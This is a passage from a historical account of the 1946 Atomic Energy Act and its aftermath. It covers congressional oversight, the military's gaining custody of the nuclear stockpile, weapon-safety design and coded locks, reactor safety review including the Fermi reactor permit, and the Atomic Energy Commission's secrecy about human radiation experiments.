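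Section 10 also barred the exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This shut out Britain and Canada, which had contributed scientists and technology to the wartime project under agreements on postwar cooperation. Most members of Congress did not know about those agreements. McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that "there would have been no McMahon Act" if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement of 1943.

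### What Congress could find out

Section 15 gave Congress a better chance of learning such things in future. It set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and allowed no more than five members from either house to belong to the same party. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. That is a stronger duty than answering questions, because a committee can ask only about things it already suspects. The Joint Committee could also compel witnesses and documents and hire its own technical experts.

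Congress sent every bill mainly concerning atomic energy to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which ended the kind of dispute over committee jurisdiction that had slowed the War Department's bill in 1945. The committee's eighteen members would learn far more about the subject than their colleagues, who would depend on them for advice even though the members could not discuss it freely. The Commission had to report to the whole Congress every January and July, but Congress could let it account for part of its money by its own certification alone.

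Section 15 required the Commission to keep the Joint Committee informed of its own activities but placed no such duty on other agencies. Once the President had ordered weapons delivered to the armed forces, the section did not require the War or Navy Department to tell the committee what happened to them. The committee could demand evidence from the departments, but it would first need to know there was something to ask about.

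Congress kept a firmer hold on peaceful uses of atomic energy than on bomb production. Before licensing any new industrial or commercial use, the Commission had to report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects of that use. The President then sent the report to Congress, and the Commission could not issue a license until Congress had been in session for another 90 days. The Act did not require this report or delay for bomb production.

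### Safety standards and who enforced them

The 1945 debate had paid little attention to accidents, but the Act provided for them. Section 12 authorized the Commission to set whatever standards it thought "necessary or desirable" to protect health and reduce the risk of explosions and other accidents. The standards could cover the production and use of fissionable material and of the radioactive byproducts of making or using it. The Commission could decide whether to set a given standard and how strict to make it.

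Other provisions were mandatory. Contracts for producing fissionable material had to require the company to follow the Commission's safety rules and accept frequent inspections by Commission employees. Research contracts had to include health and hazard provisions, though the Commission decided their content. The Commission had to refuse fissionable material to applicants who were not equipped to meet its safety standards, and take back material from those who broke them. A willful violation of a safety regulation could bring two years in prison and a $5,000 fine, and the Commission could ask a court to stop a dangerous practice. Congress also directed the Commission to support research on protecting health during atomic work.

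These powers let the Commission regulate others. When General Electric ran Hanford, it had to meet the Commission's standards and admit its inspectors. But the Commission owned Hanford, set its production goals and wrote the standards, so it had to judge whether its own plant was safe enough while also being responsible for the plant's plutonium production. The Act named no separate body to check that judgment. The Commission could seek court orders against a person who broke its rules, but these were no remedy against the Commission itself, because section 18 defined "person" broadly enough to include the Army but excluded the Commission and its staff when they were carrying out authorized functions.

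Some outside checks remained. The President could use his yearly decisions on production to slow a program he thought unsafe. The Joint Committee could investigate an accident, and the Military Liaison Committee could object to how the Commission stored bombs if it thought this harmed the departments' work. Section 14 let courts review the Commission's decisions under the general law on federal agencies. None of these bodies was responsible for inspecting plants or approving a reactor before construction. A neighbor of Hanford who sued would have had trouble proving a danger if the relevant measurements were Restricted Data.

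In the first section of the Act, Congress conceded that it could not yet foresee the effects of atomic energy and that any law on the subject would need revision. The Act made the Joint Committee and the Commission responsible for proposing changes.

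## Custody and safety of the weapons, 1947 to 1990

The Army transferred its bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission in the last weeks of 1946, and the Commission took formal charge on January 1, 1947. On April 3, David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, briefed Truman on the stockpile. The written report had a blank for the number of bombs, so Lilienthal told Truman in person that it was about 13. None of the bombs was assembled, and no competent team was available to assemble one. Truman was shocked, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). Wellerstein (2012) points out in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have taken weeks to launch.

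Section 6 of the 1946 Act let the President order weapons delivered to the armed forces. The services could therefore gain custody by persuading the President, without returning to Congress, and they began trying almost at once.

### The services' bid for custody

In January 1947 the Army and Navy created the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, a joint organization under Groves. It worked at Sandia Base in Albuquerque, New Mexico, alongside the Commission's weapons engineers, and the two staffs distrusted each other. Groves suggested asking the President to hand over all the weapons. In November General Brereton, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the armed forces could be ready to use the bombs only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons."

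Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to look after. The bombs needed constant inspection and testing, and skilled inspectors might also notice ways to improve the design. The General Advisory Committee agreed in February 1948 that there were sound technical reasons to wait before transferring custody to the military.

General Kenneth Nichols, who replaced Groves that spring, argued for the services that a commander planning an attack must know the location and condition of every weapon, and that crews will trust a bomb only if they have handled and repaired it. He also thought it dangerous to split control of one function between two agencies, because each might wait for the other in an emergency. Donald Carpenter, an arms company executive and the liaison committee's first civilian chairman, proposed a compromise in which the military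 would hold the weapons and the Commission would have access to them for research. Lilienthal refused, conceding only that the Commission could not keep custody of weapons deployed at overseas bases.

The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin on June 24, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe but kept the atomic bombs in the United States. On July 21 James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, asked for military custody of the whole stockpile, with the support of all three services. Truman announced his refusal three days later. In a letter that reached Forrestal in August, he cited public policy, the close relation between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangement and the general world situation. According to Forrestal, Truman had also said he might reconsider after the November election.

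Lilienthal also had nontechnical reasons. Wellerstein reads his journals as showing that he thought the military was much too eager to use the bomb and that he wanted the new agency to defend its authority from the start.

In practice, civilian custody already depended on the military. At a storage site code-named Baker in 1950, eleven Commission employees supervised about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons. Other sites worked in the same way, and the Commission had neither the staff nor a plan to do without the soldiers. This arrangement undercut Bradbury's argument that soldiers could not learn the work. The Commission's employees still mattered, because the military had no right to take a weapon away without an order from the President. But in 1951 at least one commissioner thought that custody had become "an empty concept."

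### How the military gained the stockpile, 1950 to 1961

Early bombs had a large assembly of explosives, electronics and casing, and a separate small capsule of nuclear material that a crew inserted before use. The military could therefore hold the assembly without having a working bomb. In June 1950 Truman gave the services 90 assemblies for training. After the Korean War began, he let them keep others in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The capsules stayed with the Commission in the United States, and aircraft would fly them out in an emergency.

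In April 1951 Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, learned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked Truman for some complete weapons, and he called the White House. Truman invited him over on April 6 but had already decided to approve the request. According to Y-12's *AEC and control of nuclear weapons*, Truman was worried about Chinese and Soviet forces massing near Korea. The weapons went to Guam in June under the Air Force chief of staff. Dean thought the Commission had now lost responsibility for some of the bombs held ready for war.

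In September 1952 Truman agreed that the Defense Department should hold all weapons kept abroad, and as many at home as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness." He kept the decision to use them. That wording set no fixed limit on the military's share, and Eisenhower interpreted it broadly. In June 1953 he approved the transfer of enough capsules to match assemblies the military already held in places under American control. In December 1954 he approved a plan to spread weapons among bases at home and overseas.

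The Commission did not consistently resist giving up custody. In 1954 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, proposed that it keep custody of the dispersed weapons, but the Commission sided with the Secretary of Defense. It did object to giving up hydrogen bombs. In August 1955 Eisenhower let it keep custody of weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The Commission then had to send small groups of custodians to live on military bases, lock up the capsules and rely largely on the Defense Department's communications. The Joint Chiefs complained that this slowed the forces down. In June 1956 the Commission agreed that military officers could act as its custodians on ships and in transit, and from February 1957 they did so wherever the military had dispersed high-yield weapons. An officer could therefore guard a hydrogen bomb for the Commission while belonging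 to the force meant to use it. Eisenhower ended the arrangement in February 1959 by giving the Defense Department all the dispersed weapons.

A Department of Defense history gives yearly stockpile totals, but censors blacked out each agency's share. Other figures in the history, together with Wellerstein's estimates, show how the shares changed.

| Date | Stockpile | Military share |
|---|---|---|
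| 1947 | 13 | None |
| Early 1953 | About 1,000 | A few dozen weapons |
| December 1954 | 1,630 in mid-1954 | 19 percent of nuclear components (authorized, not all delivered) |
| July 1955 | 2,280 | 40 percent of nuclear components (planned) |
| 1961 | About 18,000 | About 90 percent |

In May 1961 the Commission's new chairman sent the White House a history of the dispute. According to a summary attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, the Commission's concerted efforts to invoke civilian control ended in the spring of 1956, and presidential orders for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left it with less than 10 percent of the stockpile.

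Wellerstein gives three connected reasons for the change. Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, speed mattered more. Later commissioners cared less about custody than Lilienthal had, or trusted the military more. New weapons had their nuclear material sealed inside, which made it hard for one agency to hold the capsule while another held the rest. He adds that designers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the government's main concern.

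The President also gave up some control over the remaining weapons. Under a 1956 agreement, the Commission's entire finished stockpile would pass to the military automatically if one of several senior commanders declared a defense emergency. A 1960 revision required an order from the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority. In 1956 Eisenhower authorized in advance the use of nuclear weapons in air defense. That November he made the Defense Department responsible for the safety of weapons at its bases, although the Commission's laboratories still designed them.

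### The hydrogen bomb advice

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, while the custody dispute was still open. Some American physicists and officials wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion. It might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody yet knew how to make it work. The Commission and its scientific advisers had to decide whether to support its development.

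The General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October, and all eight members present advised against a crash program. According to Y-12's summary, they preferred to expand the atomic arsenal and considered the hydrogen bomb too destructive to have any purely military purpose. Six members, including James Conant, wrote that the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join in renouncing it. Both groups thought atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with if the Soviet Union built the weapon first.

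Three of the five commissioners, Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, then opposed going ahead. Strauss and Dean supported it, though Dean wanted to approach the Soviet government first. The Joint Chiefs answered that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have such a weapon if the United States did not. Senator McMahon, who had led the fight for a civilian commission and now chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, was among the bomb's strongest supporters. He told Truman that he saw no moral line between one huge explosion and many smaller ones doing the same damage.

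Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him. On January 31, 1950, he directed the Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. The Commission tested the first full-scale device on November 1, 1952.

The 1946 Act had given the President a panel of civilian scientists and a civilian agency that could tell him the military was asking for the wrong weapon. He heard their objections and overruled them, as the law allowed. The episode is also a poor guide to how civilians will behave, because civilians led both sides of the dispute.

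A less famous dispute that year concerned the number of ordinary atomic bombs. In May 1949 the Military Liaison Committee sent the Commission a much larger requirement, based on new targeting plans. Lilienthal thought it arbitrary. Truman ordered a joint review, but Lilienthal came to believe that Johnson did not intend to let the Commission or the State Department into military planning. The draft report recommended a substantial increase, and the Soviet test made that hard to oppose. The Commission could question the number, but it lacked the targeting information it needed to propose another.

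### One-point safety

The sealed weapons that weakened civilian custody also made accidents more dangerous. If a bomber crashed while the bomb's nuclear capsule was stored elsewhere, the explosives could go off but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In a sealed weapon the nuclear core, or pit, is already inside the explosives, so safety depends much more on the weapon's design.

To produce a nuclear explosion, the high explosive around the pit must detonate in a precise pattern that squeezes the pit evenly. A bullet or a crash is more likely to set it off at a single point. A weapon is "one-point safe" if that kind of detonation produces almost no nuclear yield. Designers could not assume that a weapon would meet this standard. Citizendium's *One-point safe criterion* reports that the first one-point test of a fully assembled bomb, in 1957, gave a yield equivalent to 55 tons of TNT.

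Carl Walske, the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, set numerical limits for the standard in 1968. After a detonation at any one point in the explosive, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT could be no more than one in a million. The nuclear design had to meet this limit without an added safety device. Before launch, the chance of a faulty component setting off a weapon could be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each accident or other exposure to abnormal conditions. These limits came from the Defense Department's side, so the safety effort was not solely the civilians' work.

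A good accident record cannot show that weapons meet limits this strict. Even if a thousand weapons went through serious accidents without a nuclear explosion, that would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk greater than about three in a thousand per accident, which is 3,000 times the limit. The designers therefore had to rely on tests of individual parts, calculations and an argument about how the parts would fail together.

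An accident had already given strong reason for caution. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, and most of its arming sequence ran as it would have in an attack. Engineers from Sandia, the Commission laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical systems, concluded that one switch in the "safe" position had prevented a detonation. The National Security Archive (2022) published their reports along with a history of Sandia's safety work by William Stevens, a former Sandia official.

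### The 1960 inspection and the coded locks

Sandia also worried that someone might deliberately set off a weapon without authority. This risk grew as the United States placed bombs with its allies in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). By 1960 NATO's American commander had authorized some allied squadrons to keep two aircraft armed with American nuclear weapons on fifteen-minute alert. An American custodian was supposed to control each weapon until NATO received authority to use it.

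Members of Congress disagreed about whether this arrangement counted as American custody. Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, thought possession became joint once a bomb was loaded on an allied plane. Representative Chet Holifield accepted the arrangement while the plane was on the ground but thought American custody ended at takeoff. The Defense and State Departments maintained that the United States kept possession throughout. According to Ramey's *The JCAE and the Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, the argument became public in February 1960, when a New York newspaper printed a well-informed story the morning after a closed hearing.

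The Commission already had a duty to keep the Joint Committee informed, and in 1954 Congress gave the Defense Department the same duty. The department did not always comply. Holifield led a group from the committee around NATO bases in late 1960 and found that nobody had promptly told the committee about the decision to put armed allied aircraft on alert. He reported that the department broke the law when it waited for the committee to ask or find things out elsewhere.

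His group recommended protecting weapons from rifle fire, training more bomb-disposal staff and improving plans for evacuating weapons in an emergency. It also wanted all nuclear weapons in NATO Europe to have coded locks, later called permissive action links, which stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had earlier asked Harold Agnew and John Foster, scientists from the Commission's weapons laboratories, to study such devices. In October 1961 Sandia also recommended coded controls and a rule that nobody should have access to a weapon alone.

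The Joint Chiefs thought the weapons in Europe were safe enough for their purpose, and doubted that one device could improve both safety and readiness. A lock could leave a crew with a useless bomb if the code arrived late or the mechanism jammed. Kennedy disagreed, and stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way. On June 6, 1962, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), he ordered locks for all weapons assigned to NATO, for both American and allied forces. The Commission was to pay for the locks. The order did not cover the whole arsenal, and in August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision about long-range missiles in the United States until a feasibility study was ready.

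The locks restored some of the control the government had lost along with custody. A squadron could now possess a bomb without being able to explode it. The Defense Department's custody history concludes that the department won its battle for custody but would soon "lose the war for control of nuclear weapons," perhaps because of Holifield's report.

Having a second agency helped with American forces too. A safety review of the Navy's Polaris A-3 missile showed that a knowledgeable crew member could launch it without authorization by tampering with metal shields. The Navy offered changes, but Richard Shay, a Commission official, did not think they went far enough. Walske agreed with him, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on a better remedy. Shay needed support from inside the Defense Department, but because he worked for the Commission, the Navy could not have ordered him to drop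 the matter.

### Sandia's campaign for safer electrical systems

By 1972 Sandia had designed a way to protect the parts needed to detonate a weapon, by putting them behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Two switches, called strong links, control the only electrical path through the barrier. One closes when the operator enters a specific signal, and the other when it senses the motion of a real flight. Each has no more than about a one in a thousand chance of closing by accident. If they fail independently, the chance that both close by accident is no more than about one in a million, which meets Walske's limit. A third part, the weak link, breaks in a fire before the strong links can fail, and leaves the weapon unable to detonate.

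The first bomb with this system entered the stockpile in 1977. Fitting it to existing weapons took much longer. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, sent a letter warning that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed new safety equipment or retirement. Stevens recalled "mostly delaying actions" at both the Pentagon and the Commission. Sandia's staff carried a board of burned and crushed weapon parts to show what an accident could do. Their briefing angered Donald Cotter, then chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, and other defense officials, who took it as an attack on their management of the stockpile.

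Some of the resistance came from pride. When Sandia's engineers described an earlier safety device as a "goofproofer," Air Force officers replied that they had no personnel who goofed off. But the services also had serious reasons. Bombers on alert had to be ready to take off within minutes, and work on a weapon took it out of service. Every added switch was one more part that had to work in war. Safety features could also add weight. Insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a crash, has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the ordinary kind, so a warhead needs more of it. Finally, money for old weapons competed with money for the new ones that the services expected to replace them.

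In a 1984 directive, the Defense Department called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements," but the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's weapons work, made public health and safety the "paramount concern" in its own rules. The Energy Department's rule gave Sandia's engineers an official basis for their complaints, but the engineers could not make the Air Force take a weapon off its planes.

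The weapon that caused the most concern was a short-range attack missile carried by bombers on alert. A fire during an engine-start drill could have scattered plutonium or, in the worst case, caused a nuclear explosion. Sandia began warning of the danger in 1974 but had to go outside both departments to get the missile removed. In 1989 and 1990 Senator John Glenn took an interest, the laboratory directors testified to Congress, and The Washington Post published the story. The Air Force took the missile off its alert bombers in 1990, and Defense Secretary Richard Cheney made the ban permanent before the end of the year.

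Civilian institutions were also slow. The Commission contributed to the delays of 1974, and senior Energy Department officials later avoided questions about the missile. Los Alamos considered in 1960 whether one accidental detonation could set off neighboring weapons, but in 1975 it was still writing that "there may be a problem." The Energy Department had no permanent head for its weapons programs for more than three years before October 1990. The design laboratories relied on two-dimensional computer models of accidents until the late 1980s, when faster computers made three-dimensional models possible. The designers then found that they had underestimated the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion for some warheads.

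### The Drell panel

The controversy over the missile led the House Armed Services Committee to appoint a panel of three physicists, Sidney Drell, Charles Townes and John Foster. Foster had advised the Joint Committee on coded locks thirty years before. Their report to the committee, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), found that 52 percent of the stockpile had Sandia's electrical system. The panel endorsed the 1985 findings of a presidential group, which had called it "distressing" that the government knew how to improve safety in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984.

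The panel also praised the services for handling weapons carefully. No American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, and none had scattered plutonium in an accident since the Air Force stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert in 1968. When the laboratories found a serious fault in some nuclear artillery shells, the departments dealt with it quickly.

The panel mainly criticized how the two departments made decisions together. The Nuclear Weapons Council, which settled disputes between them, had two members from the Defense Department and one from the Energy Department. The panel recommended that the Energy Department's member chair it on safety questions. It also proposed joint teams to look for faults in each design, with direct access to both Secretaries and no members from the group that designed the weapon. If a team raised a doubt, the panel wanted the builders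 to bear the burden of proving the weapon safe.

One of the panel's recommendations was to let civilians hold the senior military applications post inside the civilian agency. A provision from the 1946 compromise still required an active-duty officer in that post. The officer now chaired a safety committee on which most members were also serving officers, some of them senior to the chairman, and the panel thought this put the chairman's career at risk.

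The panel did not think civilian designers had settled every safety question correctly. The warhead for the Navy's new Trident II missile used ordinary high explosive and sat close to a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. The departments had accepted that design in 1983. A shutdown at the plant that made the pits was holding up production, and the panel asked for a review during the delay of whether to redesign the missile.

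Critics doubted that more safety work was worth the money. Kidder's *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons* called the nuclear safety record perfect. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* found that upgrading weapons bought far less safety per dollar than other federal safety spending. It added that nobody was known to have been injured by a nuclear weapon in an accident, except possibly cleanup crew members. But the value of the upgrades depends on the likelihood of an accidental nuclear explosion, which Stevens thought nobody could ever really know.

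## Safety and secrecy in the Commission's plants, reactors and tests, 1947 to 1974

In weapons work, the Commission and the Defense Department could check each other's judgment about safety. The Commission had no such counterpart for its plants and reactors, although it both owned them and wrote their safety rules. The Army ran nothing on that scale after 1946, so there is no direct way to tell whether it would have handled safety better or worse. The record does show how a civilian agency responded when its own experts, Congress and the public questioned the safety of its work.

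### The Reactor Safeguard Committee

In June 1947 the Commission set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, a group of outside experts under the physicist Edward Teller, to review the dangers of each reactor. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984), a history written for the agency that later took over nuclear licensing, most industries had learned about safety from their failures. Teller thought that was impossible with reactors because one bad accident could endanger a whole city, so "the trials had to be on paper."

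The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and then design equipment to prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they could, they judged the designers' analysis inadequate. The committee's first engineer objected that safeguards should rest on experience, of which there was almost none, and resigned after one meeting.

By 1951 the Commission required a written hazards report on every planned reactor. Designers had to list what could go wrong, give the experiments and assumptions behind their calculations, and estimate how much radioactive material might escape. They also had to describe the site's drainage, weather, earthquake risk and population. These reports were an early form of what engineers now call a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

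The committee was unpopular, and Teller's friends called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. It had no power to stop a reactor, and the commissioners did not ask it how to weigh a hazard against the needs of the program, which they considered their own decision. In 1950 they added a second committee to advise on reactor sites, and in July 1953 they merged the two into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

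### From distance to containment

The Reactor Safeguard Committee's first remedy was to keep people away. In 1950 it proposed a rule of thumb for the radius around a reactor within which nobody should live:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The rule assumed that the reactor had no containment building to hold back radioactive material in an accident.

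The rule was workable for a small reactor. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957) concerns a test reactor with a heat output of up to 60 megawatts, planned for a site three miles south of Sandusky, Ohio. For 60,000 kilowatts, the rule gives a radius of about 2.4 miles and an area of about 19 square miles. The city would be just outside the circle.

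A large power plant of the kind utilities were ordering by the late 1960s produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, or 3,000,000 kilowatts. The square root of 3,000,000 is about 1,732, which gives a radius of more than 17 miles and an area of about 940 square miles, nearly the size of Rhode Island. Because the radius grows with the square root of the heat, the area grows in proportion to the heat, and fifty times the heat requires fifty times the land. The government could find that much empty land in Idaho or Washington State, but a utility could not buy it near the cities it served.

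Designers therefore began to enclose reactors in strong, nearly airtight shells called containment buildings. Alco Products' *Hazards Summary Report for the Army Package Power Reactor* (1955) called containment "of the utmost" importance for a small reactor because it would stand near Washington. Under the Commission's 1962 site rules, applicants used an assumed release of radioactive material, the building's leak rate, and the local weather to calculate the required distances around a reactor. A large plant with good containment could then have an exclusion radius of less than a mile.

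Relying on containment buildings instead of distance made nuclear power near cities possible, but it also made safety depend more on whether the Commission listened to its experts. Distance protects people even if the engineers have misunderstood the reactor, whereas a containment building has to survive the accident, and experts had to judge whether it would.

### Promoter and regulator

The 1946 monopoly left private companies little reason to take part in atomic energy, and secrecy discouraged them further. Time reported that a committee of businessmen called in by the Commission told the commissioners that industry could not help until it learned much more about the program. The committee's chairman, James Parker, was president of the Detroit Edison utility.

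The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and operate reactors under license. It required the Commission to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful uses of atomic energy and also to protect public health and safety, so the Commission had to regulate an industry it was trying to create.

Members of the Joint Committee considered giving development and regulation to separate agencies. According to Mazuzan and Walker, they decided against it for practical reasons. Few people understood reactors, and two agencies would have competed to hire them. The technology was also at such an early stage that separate agencies might have worked against each other and held back the new industry. The conflict of interest within a single agency seemed minor by comparison.

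The conflict soon showed in how the Commission approached its new job. In early 1955 Willard Libby, a chemist and commissioner, told his colleagues that the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the technology before it was born. The Commission put licensing in a Division of Civilian Application, which also helped companies enter the business. The division's reactor safety staff at first consisted of an engineer, a physicist and two secretaries, though it had fourteen professionals within a year. In 1956 Rogers McCullough, who chaired the safeguards committee, took leave from the chemical company Monsanto to become the division's deputy director for hazards. He continued to chair the committee, which was supposed to give independent advice, and some of its members were uneasy about his holding both posts.

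### The Fermi reactor

The first serious test came in 1956, over a reactor planned for Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The Power Reactor Development Company, a private group led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison, wanted to build the plant and name it after Enrico Fermi. The reactor would be a fast breeder, cooled by liquid sodium and designed to make more fuel than it used.

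The Commission had little experience with this design, and its small experimental breeder in Idaho had already had an accident. In most reactors, a rise in temperature slows the nuclear reaction, but in the Idaho breeder it had sometimes sped the reaction up. During a test on November 29, 1955, the operator misunderstood a signal and used the slower of two ways to shut the reactor down. Part of the core melted in an event that lasted about two seconds. Engineers later concluded that the fuel rods had bowed in the heat and sped up the reaction.

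The company applied for a construction permit in January 1956. The safeguards committee met on June 3 and wrote in a letter dated June 6 that it knew of no facts or calculations showing the reactor to be unsafe for the site. But it said there was "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public, and it doubted that the company could get enough evidence before the planned start of operation. The committee wanted more experiments on temperature and on whether the containment would survive a meltdown. It also wanted the Commission to speed up a second experimental breeder that could serve as a prototype.

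The members had agreed on the letter, but some were more worried than others. Harvey Brooks, who led the subcommittee on fast reactors, was about 95 percent confident that the proposed experiments would settle the known questions, while some colleagues put the figure as low as 50 percent. Even Brooks was less confident about the questions nobody had thought of. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, some in matters of "apparently trivial detail," and that the purpose of a prototype was to find them.

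Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, seemed to have made up his mind before the agency decided. On June 28 he told a House appropriations subcommittee that he would attend the plant's groundbreaking on August 8. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the safeguards committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee, partly to support a request for more research money. Murray also told Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, about the letter.

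Anderson asked for a copy of the letter. The Commission sent one on July 13 but asked the Joint Committee to keep it "administratively confidential," and the Joint Committee returned it. The Commission also refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan. Its officials argued that advisers would be less frank if their advice became public, and that the letter would mislead people who had not followed the rest of the review. These were reasonable concerns, but Harold Price, the head of licensing, had already given the applicant a copy in mid-June.

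Price's staff agreed with the safeguards committee about which problems were unsolved, but was more hopeful about solving them. The company had promised to do many of the tests that the committee wanted. Price proposed a permit that would let the company build the reactor but not operate it until it had solved the safety problems. McCullough told the commissioners that his view had not changed since June. On August 1, Strauss, Libby and Harold Vance voted for the permit, and Murray voted against it. Vance acknowledged that the Commission would not ordinarily grant a permit before an applicant had met reasonable safety requirements, but he thought that waiting might delay an important program. The majority refused Murray's request that the press release mention the split vote.

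The decision was easier to defend than the secrecy. A reactor under construction could not melt down, and the Commission could still refuse an operating license. McCullough himself told his committee a week later that he considered the result "temporarily a happy solution." But refusing the license would become harder as the company spent more money.

Three labor unions with members in the area, encouraged by Anderson, challenged the permit on August 31. The Commission granted them a hearing but let construction continue. On October 9 it released the June letter and admitted that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake. After the hearing, the Commission upheld the permit. A federal appeals court ruled against the Commission in June 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two on June 12, 1961. Five months before the reversal, an accident at SL-1, a small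 Army reactor in Idaho, had killed three men.

The Supreme Court held that the Commission could wait to make its final finding on safety until it considered an operating license. The Court did not decide whether the reactor was safe, because the law left that to the Commission. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, had told Anderson that the Commission could therefore make mistakes "which no one else can correct." Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company had invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant."

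The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) considered a license to start the reactor at no more than one megawatt of heat, a tiny fraction of the planned output. On October 5, 1966, some of the fuel melted, and the committee was still reviewing plans to restart the plant more than three years later, according to its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969). A loose metal plate had blocked the flow of sodium. The accident injured nobody and did not release dangerous amounts of radiation outside the plant. Its cause differed from that of the Idaho accident that had dominated the argument in 1956, and it looks more like the sort of surprise Brooks had wanted a prototype to reveal.

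### The law of 1957

Anderson called the Commission's handling of the permit a "star chamber" proceeding and ordered a study of its licensing. The study examined whether every reactor application should have a public hearing, whether safety reports should be public, and whether a separate agency should do the regulating.

The Commission opposed changing the law on all three. It resisted giving the Joint Committee's staff the safeguards committee's reports on two other reactors, even though the law required it to keep the Joint Committee informed. Strauss worried about setting a precedent, since other work, including weapons testing, also affected public health. Vance eventually persuaded his colleagues that people would lose confidence if they had to rely only on the Commission's word. The Commission released the reports but insisted that this was an exception.

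The Commission also offered concessions, hoping to prevent a law. It began to publish its staff's analysis of applications and to give notice before issuing permits, so that people could ask for a hearing. Price and the Commission's general counsel drew up plans to separate regulation from promotion inside the agency, but the commissioners postponed them.

Anderson introduced a bill in March 1957 anyway. Congress added its main provisions to the Price-Anderson Act, which became law that September. The Act made the safeguards committee a statutory body of up to fifteen members, required it to review every application for a power or test reactor, and made its reports public. It also required the Commission to hold a public hearing on each of those applications. The commissioners still appointed the committee's members and could overrule them, but could no longer overrule them without the public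 knowing. By November the committee was issuing reports under the new law, including the Sandusky report.

The same Act helped the industry by limiting what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident and committing the government to pay up to $500 million for damage beyond private insurance. To prepare for the law, Anderson had asked the Commission to estimate how bad an accident could be. In a study published in March 1957, the Commission put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, though it considered such an accident extremely unlikely. When the Commission had the study updated in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors then planned, the estimates for the worst case were much higher, and it did not publish them until 1973. The rule on public reports covered only the safeguards committee's advice, so the Commission was free to withhold other unfavorable findings.

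### The 1947 memorandum on human experiments

During and just after the war, doctors working with the Manhattan District injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn how the body handles it. The Commission inherited the records on January 1, 1947. President Bill Clinton later appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate these and other experiments. Its *ACHRE Report*, completed in 1995, traces what the Commission did with the records.

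In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, who had been the Manhattan District's deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients, which he thought the existing secrecy rules allowed. The new Commission overruled him. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, a declassification officer wrote in February 1947 that the report would have "a very poor effect on the public" and could lead to a "devastating lawsuit." The officer thought the patients had probably consented but could find no record of it.

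On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood, an officer working for the Commission, turned this into a general instruction in a memorandum. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, he sent it to H. A. Fidler, who handled declassification. Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes its main sentences, which do not mention national security. Haywood wanted officials to withhold any document on experiments with people that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits," and to classify such documents as secret.

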